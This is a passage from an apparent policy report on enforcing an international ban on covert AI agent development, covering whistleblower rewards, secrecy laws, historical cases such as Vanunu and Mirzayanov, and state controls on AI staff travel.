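An AI researcher could lose far more than $300,000 by reporting. If she would lose equity worth *L* and has a probability *q* of receiving an award *A*, she gains financially only if *qA* exceeds *L*. At the SEC's recent success rate of one in seven, an award would have to exceed $14 million to cover the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. If the award were 30 per cent of the fine, the fine would have to be about $47 million. Someone with excellent evidence would have better odds, and someone with a strong conscience would accept a loss, as Kokotajlo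 was willing to do. But the calculation leaves out future salary and the risk of prison.

A government that ran the programme itself would refuse to pay a fine. Even when a regulator wins, there may be no money to collect. In one fiscal 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with greatly advancing an investigation but paid nothing, because it had collected nothing from the wrongdoers. A verifier would therefore need other kinds of reward.

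| Reward | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fine | The violator pays, and worse violations can earn more | Worth nothing if nobody can collect the fine |
| Fixed award | Works against a government and is easy to advertise | Too small for some staff, and a temptation for liars |
| Pension | Replaces a lost career | The reporter must trust the payer for decades |
| Replacement of lost equity | Removes the largest financial loss for many company staff | Hard to value, and worth most to the executives who broke the rule |
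| Asylum for the family | Protects relatives whom a government could punish | Of little use if the relatives cannot leave |

A fixed award has the advantage of not needing a fine. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already pays such awards for information about terrorists and foreign hackers. States that joined a tool-only agreement could put money into a fund before anyone broke the rule, whereas Szilard wanted the accused government to pay. The award could also shrink for each month an employee waited after learning of the violation. By contrast, a share of the fine can tempt people to wait while the violation grows, which would be especially harmful if an agent took only two or three years to build.

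People must also know about a reward for it to motivate them. In 1953 the United States offered $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. The North Korean pilot No Kum-sok flew one to South Korea that September and received the reward, but he said he had not heard of the offer before he defected.

A pension would suit a technician who expected never to work in the industry again. Paying $300,000 a year for 20 years would cost about $4.5 million in today's money at an interest rate of 3 per cent. Senior company staff might care more about replacing lost equity. The verifier would need to value their shares at the price before the report, since the report could lower it. It would also need to cap the payment so that the leaders of a covert programme could not profit from exposing it.

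Money would not be enough for someone whose government could still punish their parents or children. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Staff of a state programme would probably value this more than cash, but it would matter much less to an American engineer reporting an American company.

### Do rewards breed false claims?

Like Rotblat, critics fear that large payments will attract invented and exaggerated reports. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's financial regulators told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also warned of malicious reports and of people who might entrap others to claim the money.

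The later results of Dey and colleagues are good evidence against the first point. On false claims, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that healthcare, with its stronger rewards, had attracted more frivolous suits. Reward schemes also have safeguards against false claims. The chip bill would require anyone seeking an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and would let officials ban people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. The SEC barred five people in fiscal 2025 for making frivolous award claims.

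IAPS adds that people are very unlikely to stage violations when the reward comes only from the wrongdoer's penalty. This is convincing for a smuggler who plans to report himself, since he would pay more than he received, but less so for an employee who encourages her company to break the rule and then reports it. A fixed award would weaken this safeguard further, because the money would not come from the penalty.

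The most important defence against invented reports is to pay only after independent confirmation, so that an invented report earns nothing unless the inventor can also fool the investigators. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2021) concludes from a mathematical model that larger rewards need tougher penalties for lying, and that reward schemes are not viable where courts often make mistakes. A verifier with little access to the accused country would be in a similar position to an unreliable court. Intelligence agencies have paid fabricators before, usually when they could not check the story themselves.

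False reports waste time even when rewards are paid late. Someone still has to sort the 27,000 tips the SEC receives in a year, although nearly all of them earn nothing. Late payment also hurts honest reporters, who may lose their income on the day they speak and wait years for an award. The verifier could pay modest living and legal costs as soon as it judged a report credible, and hold back the main award until it had evidence that the reporter could not have produced herself, such as undeclared chips that inspectors found where she said they would be. If the accused government kept the inspectors out, a true report might never qualify for the main award. The verifier could then accept satellite images or intercepted messages as confirmation, but this would increase the risk of paying for a lie.

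## What if the violator is the employee's own government?

Employment protection and rewards depend on a government enforcing them against a company. When the government runs the secret AI agent programme, it also controls the police, the prosecutors and what counts as a state secret.

Signing a treaty does not make it legal for employees to report violations to foreign verifiers unless the country also changes its own laws. Without that change, an engineer who told a foreign verifier about a forbidden project could be committing espionage under her country's criminal law, even if she was helping to enforce a treaty it had signed. People who exposed secret weapons programmes have faced the same conflict, and their governments usually put secrecy first.

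### Germany's secret air force

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have an air force. On 12 March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, printed an article by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser that hinted that Germany had one. According to BGH (1992), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on whether to reopen the case, Kreiser wrote that a coastal department of the airline Lufthansa was really a naval unit, and that the military had moved and renamed a test unit at a Berlin airfield to avoid awkward questions in parliament. He added that each unit had 30 to 40 aircraft, not all of which were always in Germany.

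Prosecutors charged both men with betraying military secrets under the Espionage Act of 1914. The prosecution's own experts testified at the closed trial that the article was accurate. In November 1931, Germany's highest court sentenced each man to 18 months in prison. The judges held that nobody had a right to denounce the country's breaches of international law in public. They said citizens owed their country loyalty and could pursue such breaches only through the proper domestic authorities.

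Ossietzky's daughter later sought a retrial, pointing out that German ordinances of 1926 had already made building military aircraft a crime punishable by up to three months in prison. If she was right, the court had punished the men who exposed the crime six times as severely as it could have punished those who committed it. The Federal Court of Justice refused because a legal error alone is not grounds for a retrial, so it never decided whether the 1931 judges had misapplied the law. The case suggests that a domestic ban on building agents would not protect a reporter unless legislators also changed the law on secrets.

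Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment. Foreign governments probably learned little from the article. A historian whom Ossietzky's daughter consulted concluded that the Allies already knew of serious violations, though not of the systematic plans behind them, and that the article added some details. The trial attracted more attention abroad because the conviction confirmed that the story was true. Even so, nobody stopped the rearmament, and Germany announced its air force in 1935.

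### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave details and photographs of its work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. According to Amnesty International (2016), Israeli agents abducted him in Italy on 30 September, a few days before the newspaper published its story. A court tried him in secret for treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full sentence, the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement (Amnesty International, 2016).

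Vanunu's punishment continued after his release in 2004. The authorities barred him from leaving Israel, visiting foreign embassies or communicating with foreigners, including journalists (Amnesty International, 2010). In 2010 they jailed him again for meeting foreigners, among them his Norwegian girlfriend (Index on Censorship, *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel*, 2010). Israel's high court refused to let him emigrate because it accepted that he still held dangerous secrets (The Irish Times, *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*). His lawyer told +972 Magazine that the press had long ago obtained everything he knew (*Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu*). The authorities renewed the restrictions as recently as July 2024 (The Online Citizen, *The man who told the truth the world already knew*, 2026).

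Vanunu's evidence led outside experts to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most people had assumed. But Israel neither confirmed the arsenal nor opened it to inspection. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he could not claim to be reporting a treaty violation, and no treaty partner had a right to follow up on his claims.

### Vil Mirzayanov and the secret decree

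Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a secret Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and another scientist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia was still working on a new kind of nerve agent, Novichok, while preparing to sign a ban on chemical weapons. Waller recounts what followed in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article written in the scientists' defence. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets and held him for 11 days, until reformers in parliament secured his transfer to house arrest. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that retroactively made the revelations a crime, and Mirzayanov faced prosecution under it.

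His closed trial began in January 1994. He refused to take part and went back to jail, but prosecutors dropped the case that March, and he later emigrated to the United States.

The prosecution did not silence everyone. Vladimir Uglev, one of the weapons' designers, published his own account in 1993, hoping that his immunity as a local councillor would protect him. He lost his job and came under criminal investigation. Officials also investigated Vladimir Petrenko, a former officer who said that the army had exposed him to a chemical agent. They reportedly accused him of both inventing his story and revealing secrets, although those accusations are hard to reconcile.

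International controls changed much more slowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its members did not add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019. That was 27 years after Mirzayanov went public and one year after a Novichok attack in England.

### What secrecy law allows today

An AI engineer on a government project would face similar laws. The table shows the main offences in five sets of laws and whether the defendant could argue that the disclosure served the public.

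| Law | Maximum penalty | Public-interest defence? |
|---|---|---|
| US Espionage Act | 10 years for each unauthorised disclosure; life, or in some cases death, for passing defence secrets to a foreign government or its citizens | No |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | 2 years | No |
| UK National Security Act 2023 | Life, if the purpose harms the country and a foreign power is involved | No |
| China's Criminal Law | Life, or death in the gravest cases, for supplying state secrets abroad | No |
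| German Criminal Code | Life in the most serious cases of treason | Partly, because some illegal secrets do not count as state secrets |

American intelligence staff and contractors can lawfully report a serious problem or a violation of law in an intelligence activity to an inspector general. Under a 1998 Act, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and get instructions on how to do so securely.

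Later laws forbid retaliation against people who use this channel, and have protected contractors since 2018. But the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and similar bodies. Their staff must normally take retaliation complaints to inspectors general instead of a court. The channel also ends with the congressional committees, so if they already knew about a covert agent programme and supported it, an employee would have nowhere else to report it lawfully.

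The Espionage Act would make it very dangerous for an employee to report a US violation to an international verifier. It punishes anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it, and judges generally do not let defendants argue that they acted for the public good. Its harshest section covers information given to foreign governments or their citizens with reason to believe it will be used "to the advantage of a foreign nation". That section could apply because evidence that the United States was breaking a treaty would help its treaty partners, and many of the verifier's inspectors would be foreign citizens.

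In Britain, a member of the intelligence services commits an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 by disclosing anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For most other officials and contractors, prosecutors must show damage. The House of Lords confirmed in 2002, in the case of former MI5 officer David Shayler, that the Act contains no public-interest defence. Britain's general whistleblowing law does not help, because it excludes disclosures that are crimes. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence in 2020, but Parliament did not include one in the National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older Official Secrets Acts.

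China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective that May. State secrets may concern science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy, so civilian AI research could qualify. The revision added rules for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked, and for data that become secret only when combined. An engineer might therefore not know which facts were safe to report. Supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to anyone abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison.

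The EU's Whistleblower Directive leaves national security to member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government's secret AI agent project might not breach EU law or any rule the Directive covers.

German law now partly solves Ossietzky's problem. Under the Criminal Code, which the legal database juris publishes in English, a fact is not a state secret if hiding it from treaty partners violates an international arms control agreement. But someone who gives such an illegal secret to a foreign power, and so risks serious harm to Germany's external security, can still receive the penalty for treason. Kreiser could probably publish his article today, but he might go to prison for sending the same facts to the French government. Someone who mistakes a lawful secret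 for an illegal one also takes a risk, because a court will normally expect them to have approached a member of parliament first. A judge also might not consider a tool-only rule an arms control agreement, since it would restrict civilian products too.

The main international standard for reform is the Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations drafted after consulting more than 500 experts and published in 2013. Under the Principles, a state should not hide the fact that it has or is acquiring weapons of mass destruction, although it may keep technical details secret. Public employees and contractors should be protected when they reasonably believe information shows wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to public safety, and report it internally or to an independent oversight body. They should also be protected if they go public because those channels have failed or would probably lead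 to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. In that case, they must reveal no more than necessary and reasonably believe that the public benefit outweighs the harm. People who do not meet all these conditions should still be able to raise a public-interest defence in court.

The Principles are not binding, and their list of wrongdoing does not include breaking an arms control treaty. They would help an AI engineer most if her country had made agent development a crime. Even then, the oversight bodies they describe are national, so a report to a foreign verifier would need a separate rule.

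### A treaty clause that overrides secrecy law

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a detailed draft rule that, like Clark and Sohn's proposal for the UN, would forbid governments to punish people who report violations. According to its commentary, nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects informants from government retaliation.

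It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith provide "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations. They could report to the international coalition or to any member state, and their relatives and close associates would also be protected. A government could not respond with dismissal, criminal charges, imprisonment or restrictions on movement. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement, and the coalition's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) calls only for "appropriate protections", which each government could define for itself.

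The more detailed clause still has gaps. It cancels confidentiality contracts that would prevent a report, but not secrecy statutes. A prosecutor could argue that charging an engineer with espionage was ordinary law enforcement and not retaliation. A safer clause would follow the German approach by providing that evidence of a violation is not secret from the verifier, and would add that delivering it is not a crime. The exemption should also cover details needed to make the report useful, such as the location of a military data centre.

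A more serious problem is that another part of the same article requires the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including reports, without filtering it. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project would therefore reach Beijing. The draft requires the technical body to protect reporters' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but in a team of twenty the contents alone might reveal who wrote the report. The drafters could fix this by having the technical body withhold such reports from the country concerned. They would also need to reconsider the rule that the Executive Council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, because the United States and China would both sit on the council and either could block an inspection of itself.

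### Asylum and the fear of paid defection

The same draft would have member states offer reporters and their families asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit. The commentary cites the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but says governments may have to amend or supplement the convention to cover AI whistleblowers. That seems right, because prosecution under an ordinary secrecy law does not usually count as persecution.

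American law has more direct precedents. A 1949 Act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 Act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology. These laws show that a country can admit such people quickly if it wants to, but they did nothing to make the home country let them leave.

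Vanunu's case shows why that matters. Norway has offered him refuge, according to Jewish News' *Nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu invited to immigrate to Norway*, but he cannot use the offer. He was also already abroad when Israeli agents seized him. A useful guarantee would therefore have to include physical protection from the reporter's first contact with the verifier, and ideally a way to get the family out before anyone at home knew about the report. (Governments also use travel bans to keep staff from leaving in the first place.)

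The draft leaves out payment, which might look like a reward for defecting. But asylum can raise the same objection, since some engineers would value it more than cash. A rival could also use the scheme to recruit talented researchers and learn lawful secrets from them.

This worry could reduce support for the clause during negotiations, but it is a weak reason to drop the clause, because intelligence agencies already recruit defectors and would continue without it. States could reduce the suspicion by sending reporters to a neutral country and paying for their support from a common fund. The host could grant temporary protection at once and decide on permanent residence after checking whether the report concerned a real violation. A reporter who had made an honest mistake would still need protection from punishment at home.

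### Orders from the top

Another proposal is for leaders to tell their own officials to report violations. Scher suggests public declarations against covert AI projects and cites as a precedent an order that CIA director James Schlesinger gave in May 1973. After learning that the agency had helped one of the Watergate conspirators, Schlesinger ordered employees to tell him about any activity, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter.

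The responses filled nearly 700 pages, later known as the "Family Jewels". They described illegal mail opening, surveillance of journalists and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The order shows that people trained to keep secrets may reveal a great deal when their own superior asks. However, Schlesinger had been director for only a few months, so he had little reason to protect those responsible. The reports also went to the agency's leadership, which kept them secret. The public learned about some of the activities only in December 1974, from the journalist Seymour Hersh.

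A leader who had approved a covert agent programme could give the same order without meaning it, but the order might still be inconvenient. Junior staff would learn from it that reporting was part of their duty, and it could help them defend themselves later. To keep the programme going, the leader would have to tell its managers privately to ignore the public order, and each of them could then testify that the violation was deliberate.

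### Would a government that means to cheat keep its promise?

A determined government could ignore a whistleblower clause. It could issue a secret decree, as Chernomyrdin did, or arrest the engineer on an unrelated charge. In a country without independent courts, there might be nobody to stop it.

The clause would be more useful where a government was divided. Waller writes that the Russian chemists first tried to raise their concerns through official channels and had no lawful way to bypass their superiors. He believes the country's elected leaders could not check what the weapons establishment was doing. A lawful route to an outside verifier could help leaders discover a violation by their own military. The protection could also outlast the government that enacted it, since a later government that decided to cheat would have to repeal it openly or break its own law.

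Punishing a reporter would also give the verifier evidence. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that if Russia did not drop the case against Mirzayanov, others would have to conclude that he had told the truth. Waller wanted the United States to treat any prosecution of the scientists as a sign of a continuing cover-up. This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, because a reporter could reveal a real, lawful secret and still be wrong about the violation. A cautious government might also call the reporter a liar instead of bringing a secrecy charge, to avoid seeming to confirm the report.

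Some governments may refuse to enact the clause at all. Szilard thought a similar refusal would look suspicious, but honest governments may also refuse, for example to protect military plans or intelligence sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of governments intend to cheat. If 60 per cent of those refuse the clause, but so do 30 per cent of honest governments, a refusal raises the chance that a government intends to cheat to only about 18 per cent. If a narrower clause reduced refusals among honest governments to 5 per cent, and cheating governments still refused at the same rate, a refusal would raise the chance to about 57 per cent.

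Enacting the clause would be weaker evidence of honesty. If a government enacted the narrower clause, the chance that it meant to cheat would fall only from 10 to about 4 per cent, since a cheat can pass a law it does not intend to obey. Other states could learn more by checking whether the law names the verifier as a lawful recipient of secrets, whether it applies to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and whether ministers can suspend it by secret decree.

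## How do states and companies keep strategic staff from talking or leaving?

Governments and companies can do a lot to prevent a report before there is anyone to prosecute. They can hire people who are unlikely to object, stop them from travelling, monitor what they send, and make their homes and status depend on their jobs. Weapons programmes have long used these controls, and since 2025 journalists have reported that AI researchers in China face some of them too.

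| Control | Effect on the decision to report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting loyal staff | Fewer people want to report | Beliefs change after hiring |
| Limiting travel and contact | Fewer people can reach a verifier or another state | Some senior staff still have to travel |
| Surveillance | Reporters expect someone to catch them | Constant suspicion can turn loyal staff against the employer |
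| Dependence on the employer for housing and status | Reporters have more to lose | Staff who have already lost their position have little left to protect |
| Pressure on relatives | Reporters fear for people they love | The whole family may leave together |

All five methods reduce *p*, each informed person's yearly chance of reporting. They barely change *n*, the number of informed people, so secret programmes also divide knowledge among their staff.

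### Closed cities and exit permits

The Soviet Union used all of these controls. It did much of its nuclear weapons work in ten closed cities, which had fences and guards and did not appear on public maps. Residents needed passes to come and go, and their relatives needed permission to visit. In return, residents had better housing and better-stocked shops than most Soviet citizens. Many residents wanted to keep the fences after the Soviet Union collapsed.

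Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad. Applicants normally had to get a reference from their workplace, and the KGB could block the trip. Officials often made a traveller's spouse or children stay behind, which gave the traveller a strong reason to return. They could also refuse a visa for years after someone had left secret work, and by then much of what the person knew might be out of date.

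Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked in the closed city of Arzamas-16 for 18 years and received the state's highest honours. He had joined the project believing that the Soviet Union needed the bomb to balance America's. But in 1968 his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad, and officials removed him from secret work. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, they refused to let him travel to collect it because he knew state secrets. Careful selection and privileges had not kept him loyal, but the state could still keep him in the country. He never tried to give weapons secrets to another country, though, so the travel ban may not have prevented any leak.

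### American passports in the early Cold War

Two British cases in 1950 showed Western governments how easily scientists could take secrets with them. In January Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, although British security officials had cleared him several times. In September Bruno Pontecorvo, who worked at Britain's atomic research centre, secretly went to the Soviet Union after a holiday in Italy. His wife and three sons went with him, so family ties did not keep him in Britain.

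In the same period, American officials refused or withdrew the passports of scientists they considered security risks. David Bohm, a physicist whose wartime calculations had been useful to the bomb project, moved to Brazil in 1951. American consular officials there took his passport and would return it only for a trip back to the United States. Martin Kamen, a chemist who had worked for the project, could not get a passport until 1955.

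Mario Daniels (2019), in *Controlling Knowledge, Controlling People*, treats travel restrictions as a way of controlling what scientists knew. Daniels and Krige argue in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* that American security officials have worried since the 1940s about how to control information that crosses borders. Customs officers can't inspect what an engineer remembers, though it can be as valuable to a rival as a machine.

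In 1958 the US Supreme Court limited these powers, ruling that the State Department could not refuse passports over people's beliefs or associations because Congress had never given it that authority.

### What is confirmed about China's AI staff

The best-documented Chinese control is a regulation on leaving and entering the country. According to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026), the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it on 22 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) contains the text. Article 4 lets government departments bar citizens from leaving if they break rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but it sets no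 time limit for this one.

Officials must normally give the person written reasons for the ban and explain how to challenge it. Article 6 lets them say nothing if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might not learn of a ban until reaching the border.

As written, Article 4 seems to require that the person has broken some rule. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control organisation, interprets it more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security might be at risk. The regulation does not mention AI, and its effect will depend more on how officials apply it than on its wording.

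### What rests on unnamed sources

Most of what outsiders know about controls on AI staff comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had warned AI leaders against visiting the United States, though there was no formal ban. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal China's progress, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips.

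According to NDTV, The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI company DeepSeek, was holding the passports of important research staff. Nobody confirmed whether the idea came from the company's managers or the government, and The Decoder said it was unclear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected.

*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, said that some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and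 Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

In September, Bloomberg's sources added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of that report, notes that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted employee's family.

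These reports are believable because they fit older practice. According to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), China has long restricted private travel by senior officials and by state executives with access to confidential information. But the two most detailed reports come from the same news agency and may share sources, so they corroborate each other less than they seem to.

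Controls in another Chinese industry, rare earths, show how much further such a system could go. According to Asia Times (2026), authorities in parts of China have tried out several measures on staff who know how to process these metals, which many electronic products need. These staff may not work for similar companies overseas for three years after leaving their jobs. People in key posts must tell the Communist Party in advance if their children plan to study abroad. Documents carry digital watermarks that trigger an alarm if they turn up overseas. There is no public evidence that AI staff face all of these measures.

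### Security inside American AI companies

American AI companies cannot stop their staff from leaving the country, so they mostly control access to information. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto computers with no internet connection and installed fingerprint scanners on some rooms. Staff working on one confidential model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared spaces. In 2024 the newspaper reported that OpenAI, Google and other companies were screening staff and recruits more strictly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how much data could leave the systems that held its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

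Companies have good reason for such measures, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes against insider threats. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

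Some AI work has also moved into classified settings, although the public examples involve using models more than developing them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for work that included nuclear security, and that June Anthropic announced models for government agencies that handle classified information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI had fired, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually take over the most advanced research and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. If that happened, secrecy law would cover people who now risk only their jobs and shares when they criticise their employers.

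### How long can controls delay a report?

Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, operated under exit controls for about 15 years before its first defection. This is good evidence that a state can keep tens of thousands of people from leaving with its secrets, but it doesn't show how much each control contributed. Compartmentalization also helped, and some of the staff who knew the secret probably approved of the work.

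An example with invented figures shows why delay is valuable. Suppose 100 people know about a covert programme, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year if they can travel freely, but a 0.1 per cent chance if they cannot. The managers restrict travel for everyone except five senior people.

| Period | Chance of exposure if all 100 can travel | Chance if only five can travel |
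|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 14% |
| 3 years | 95% | 35% |
| 10 years | Over 99.9% | 77% |

A weapons programme that needed decades would probably still be exposed, but an AI programme that needed only three years would more likely finish in secret. The five travellers, a twentieth of the group, also account for about a third of the remaining risk.

Staff who travel may matter even more, because they are often senior and know the most. Pasechnik, Biopreparat's first defector, was an institute director who left during a trip to France. A programme that poses as an ordinary business has to let some of its leaders travel to meet suppliers and attend conferences. A covert AI programme might need fewer such trips than a laboratory that depends on foreign equipment, since its staff could read research papers and download open models at home. But outsiders might notice if a company's best-known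 researchers suddenly stopped travelling.

Controls also tend to weaken when people leave their jobs. Asia Times reports that, before the new regulation, Chinese authorities could stop people from leaving the country only during a criminal investigation. Retirees and people who had resigned did not have to explain their travel plans unless they worked for foreign firms. Observers thought these gaps might be one reason for the stricter rules.

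### When controls create a reason to leave

The American treatment of Qian Xuesen shows how a control on strategic staff can backfire. Qian was a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California who had helped the American military during the war and applied for US citizenship in 1949. In 1950, officials accused him of having been a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. This gave him a reason to leave, and he decided to return to China. The government kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. The delay may have made his knowledge of American weapons less useful, but it did not reduce his ability, and after his release in 1955 he led the development of China's missiles.

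Restrictions on staff may also make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep talented people, according to ThePrint, and ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. A covert programme would then lose talent more than secrets, because people who leave early have little to reveal.

Restrictions on families might be more dangerous for the programme's managers than restrictions on the staff themselves. A researcher may accept a travel ban as part of a well-paid and prestigious job, but a daughter who cannot study abroad did not agree to the ban. Her parent may become more afraid of reporting, angrier at the employer, or both. There is no good evidence on which effect is usually stronger.

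### Why strict controls do not prove a violation

China's known travel bans and heavy surveillance can be explained by Beijing's desire to keep its technology and its best engineers, so on their own they are not good evidence of a secret agent project. Beijing has been particularly concerned about such losses since Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. China demanded that Meta undo the $2 billion purchase, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while it investigated.

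A tool-only rule would give honest developers another reason for strict security, because a thief could turn a permitted model into an agent with further training. Strict security could therefore be weak evidence of a covert programme. If 95 per cent of covert programmes restricted staff travel, but so did 80 per cent of lawful projects of similar importance, discovering the restrictions would raise the estimated probability that a project was covert from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

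More detail would help, but governments would be reluctant to provide it. A list of restricted staff could point to a secret project if, for example, it included 20 people who officially worked on office software. It would also tell foreign spies whom to recruit. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that checks on personnel force a much harsher trade-off between openness and security than checks on hardware do, so they may be unsuitable where the information is sensitive.

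A rule forbidding staff to contact the verifier would be more suspicious than a travel ban. An honest government has good reasons to stop its engineers from working for a rival, but fewer to stop them from speaking to a body whose authority it has accepted. It might still forbid contact because it believed that some of the inspectors were spies.

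## What did inspectors learn by interviewing Iraq's weapons scientists?

A verifier can choose employees to question without waiting for them to make contact. UN inspectors did this in Iraq during the 1990s and again in the months before the 2003 invasion, when they had stronger legal powers than any AI verifier is likely to get. Scientists who said the weapons were gone were largely telling the truth, but the inspectors could not be sure of it.

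### Questions built on purchase records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear work, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX and to a single biological research site. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999, reported in *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) that Iraqi officials had already cleaned the sites where they made biological agents, removed the documents and prepared cover stories.

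Purchase records discredited Iraq's cover story for its biological weapons programme. They showed that Iraq had imported large quantities of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, and nobody could explain what they were for. In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, a plant it had said would produce vaccines or protein. Inspectors had visited the plant repeatedly since 1991 and found it suspicious, partly because it had air defences, but they had no proof. Iraq admitted to two more production sites after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons industries, defected that August.

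Inspectors made more use of interviews in the VX investigation. Scientists' and technicians' answers helped them find gaps in Iraq's declarations, and other evidence helped fill those gaps, including captured documents, chemical samples, defectors' accounts and information from suppliers. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX. Neither this admission nor the one about Al Hakam came from interviews alone.

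Many interviews produced little. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes inspectors asking vague questions in the hope that an answer would give them a lead, which was not productive. Interpreters often lacked the technical vocabulary, some audio recordings were unintelligible, and interviewers who compared notes found they had understood the same answers very differently. Inspectors also tended to treat a loosely worded reply as if it were court testimony. UNMOVIC recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail and plan who will ask each question and when.

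### The right to a private interview

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). The resolution allowed UNMOVIC and the IAEA to interview anyone they wished, in Iraq or abroad, to exclude Iraqi observers, and to help interviewees and their families leave the country. It also required Iraq to name everyone who worked, or had worked, on its weapons programmes.

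The resolution bound the Iraqi government but could not compel scientists to talk, and it did not specify which country would take in their families. According to Gulf News, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, said he would interview scientists abroad if Washington assured him they could get asylum or return safely.

### Fourteen interviews

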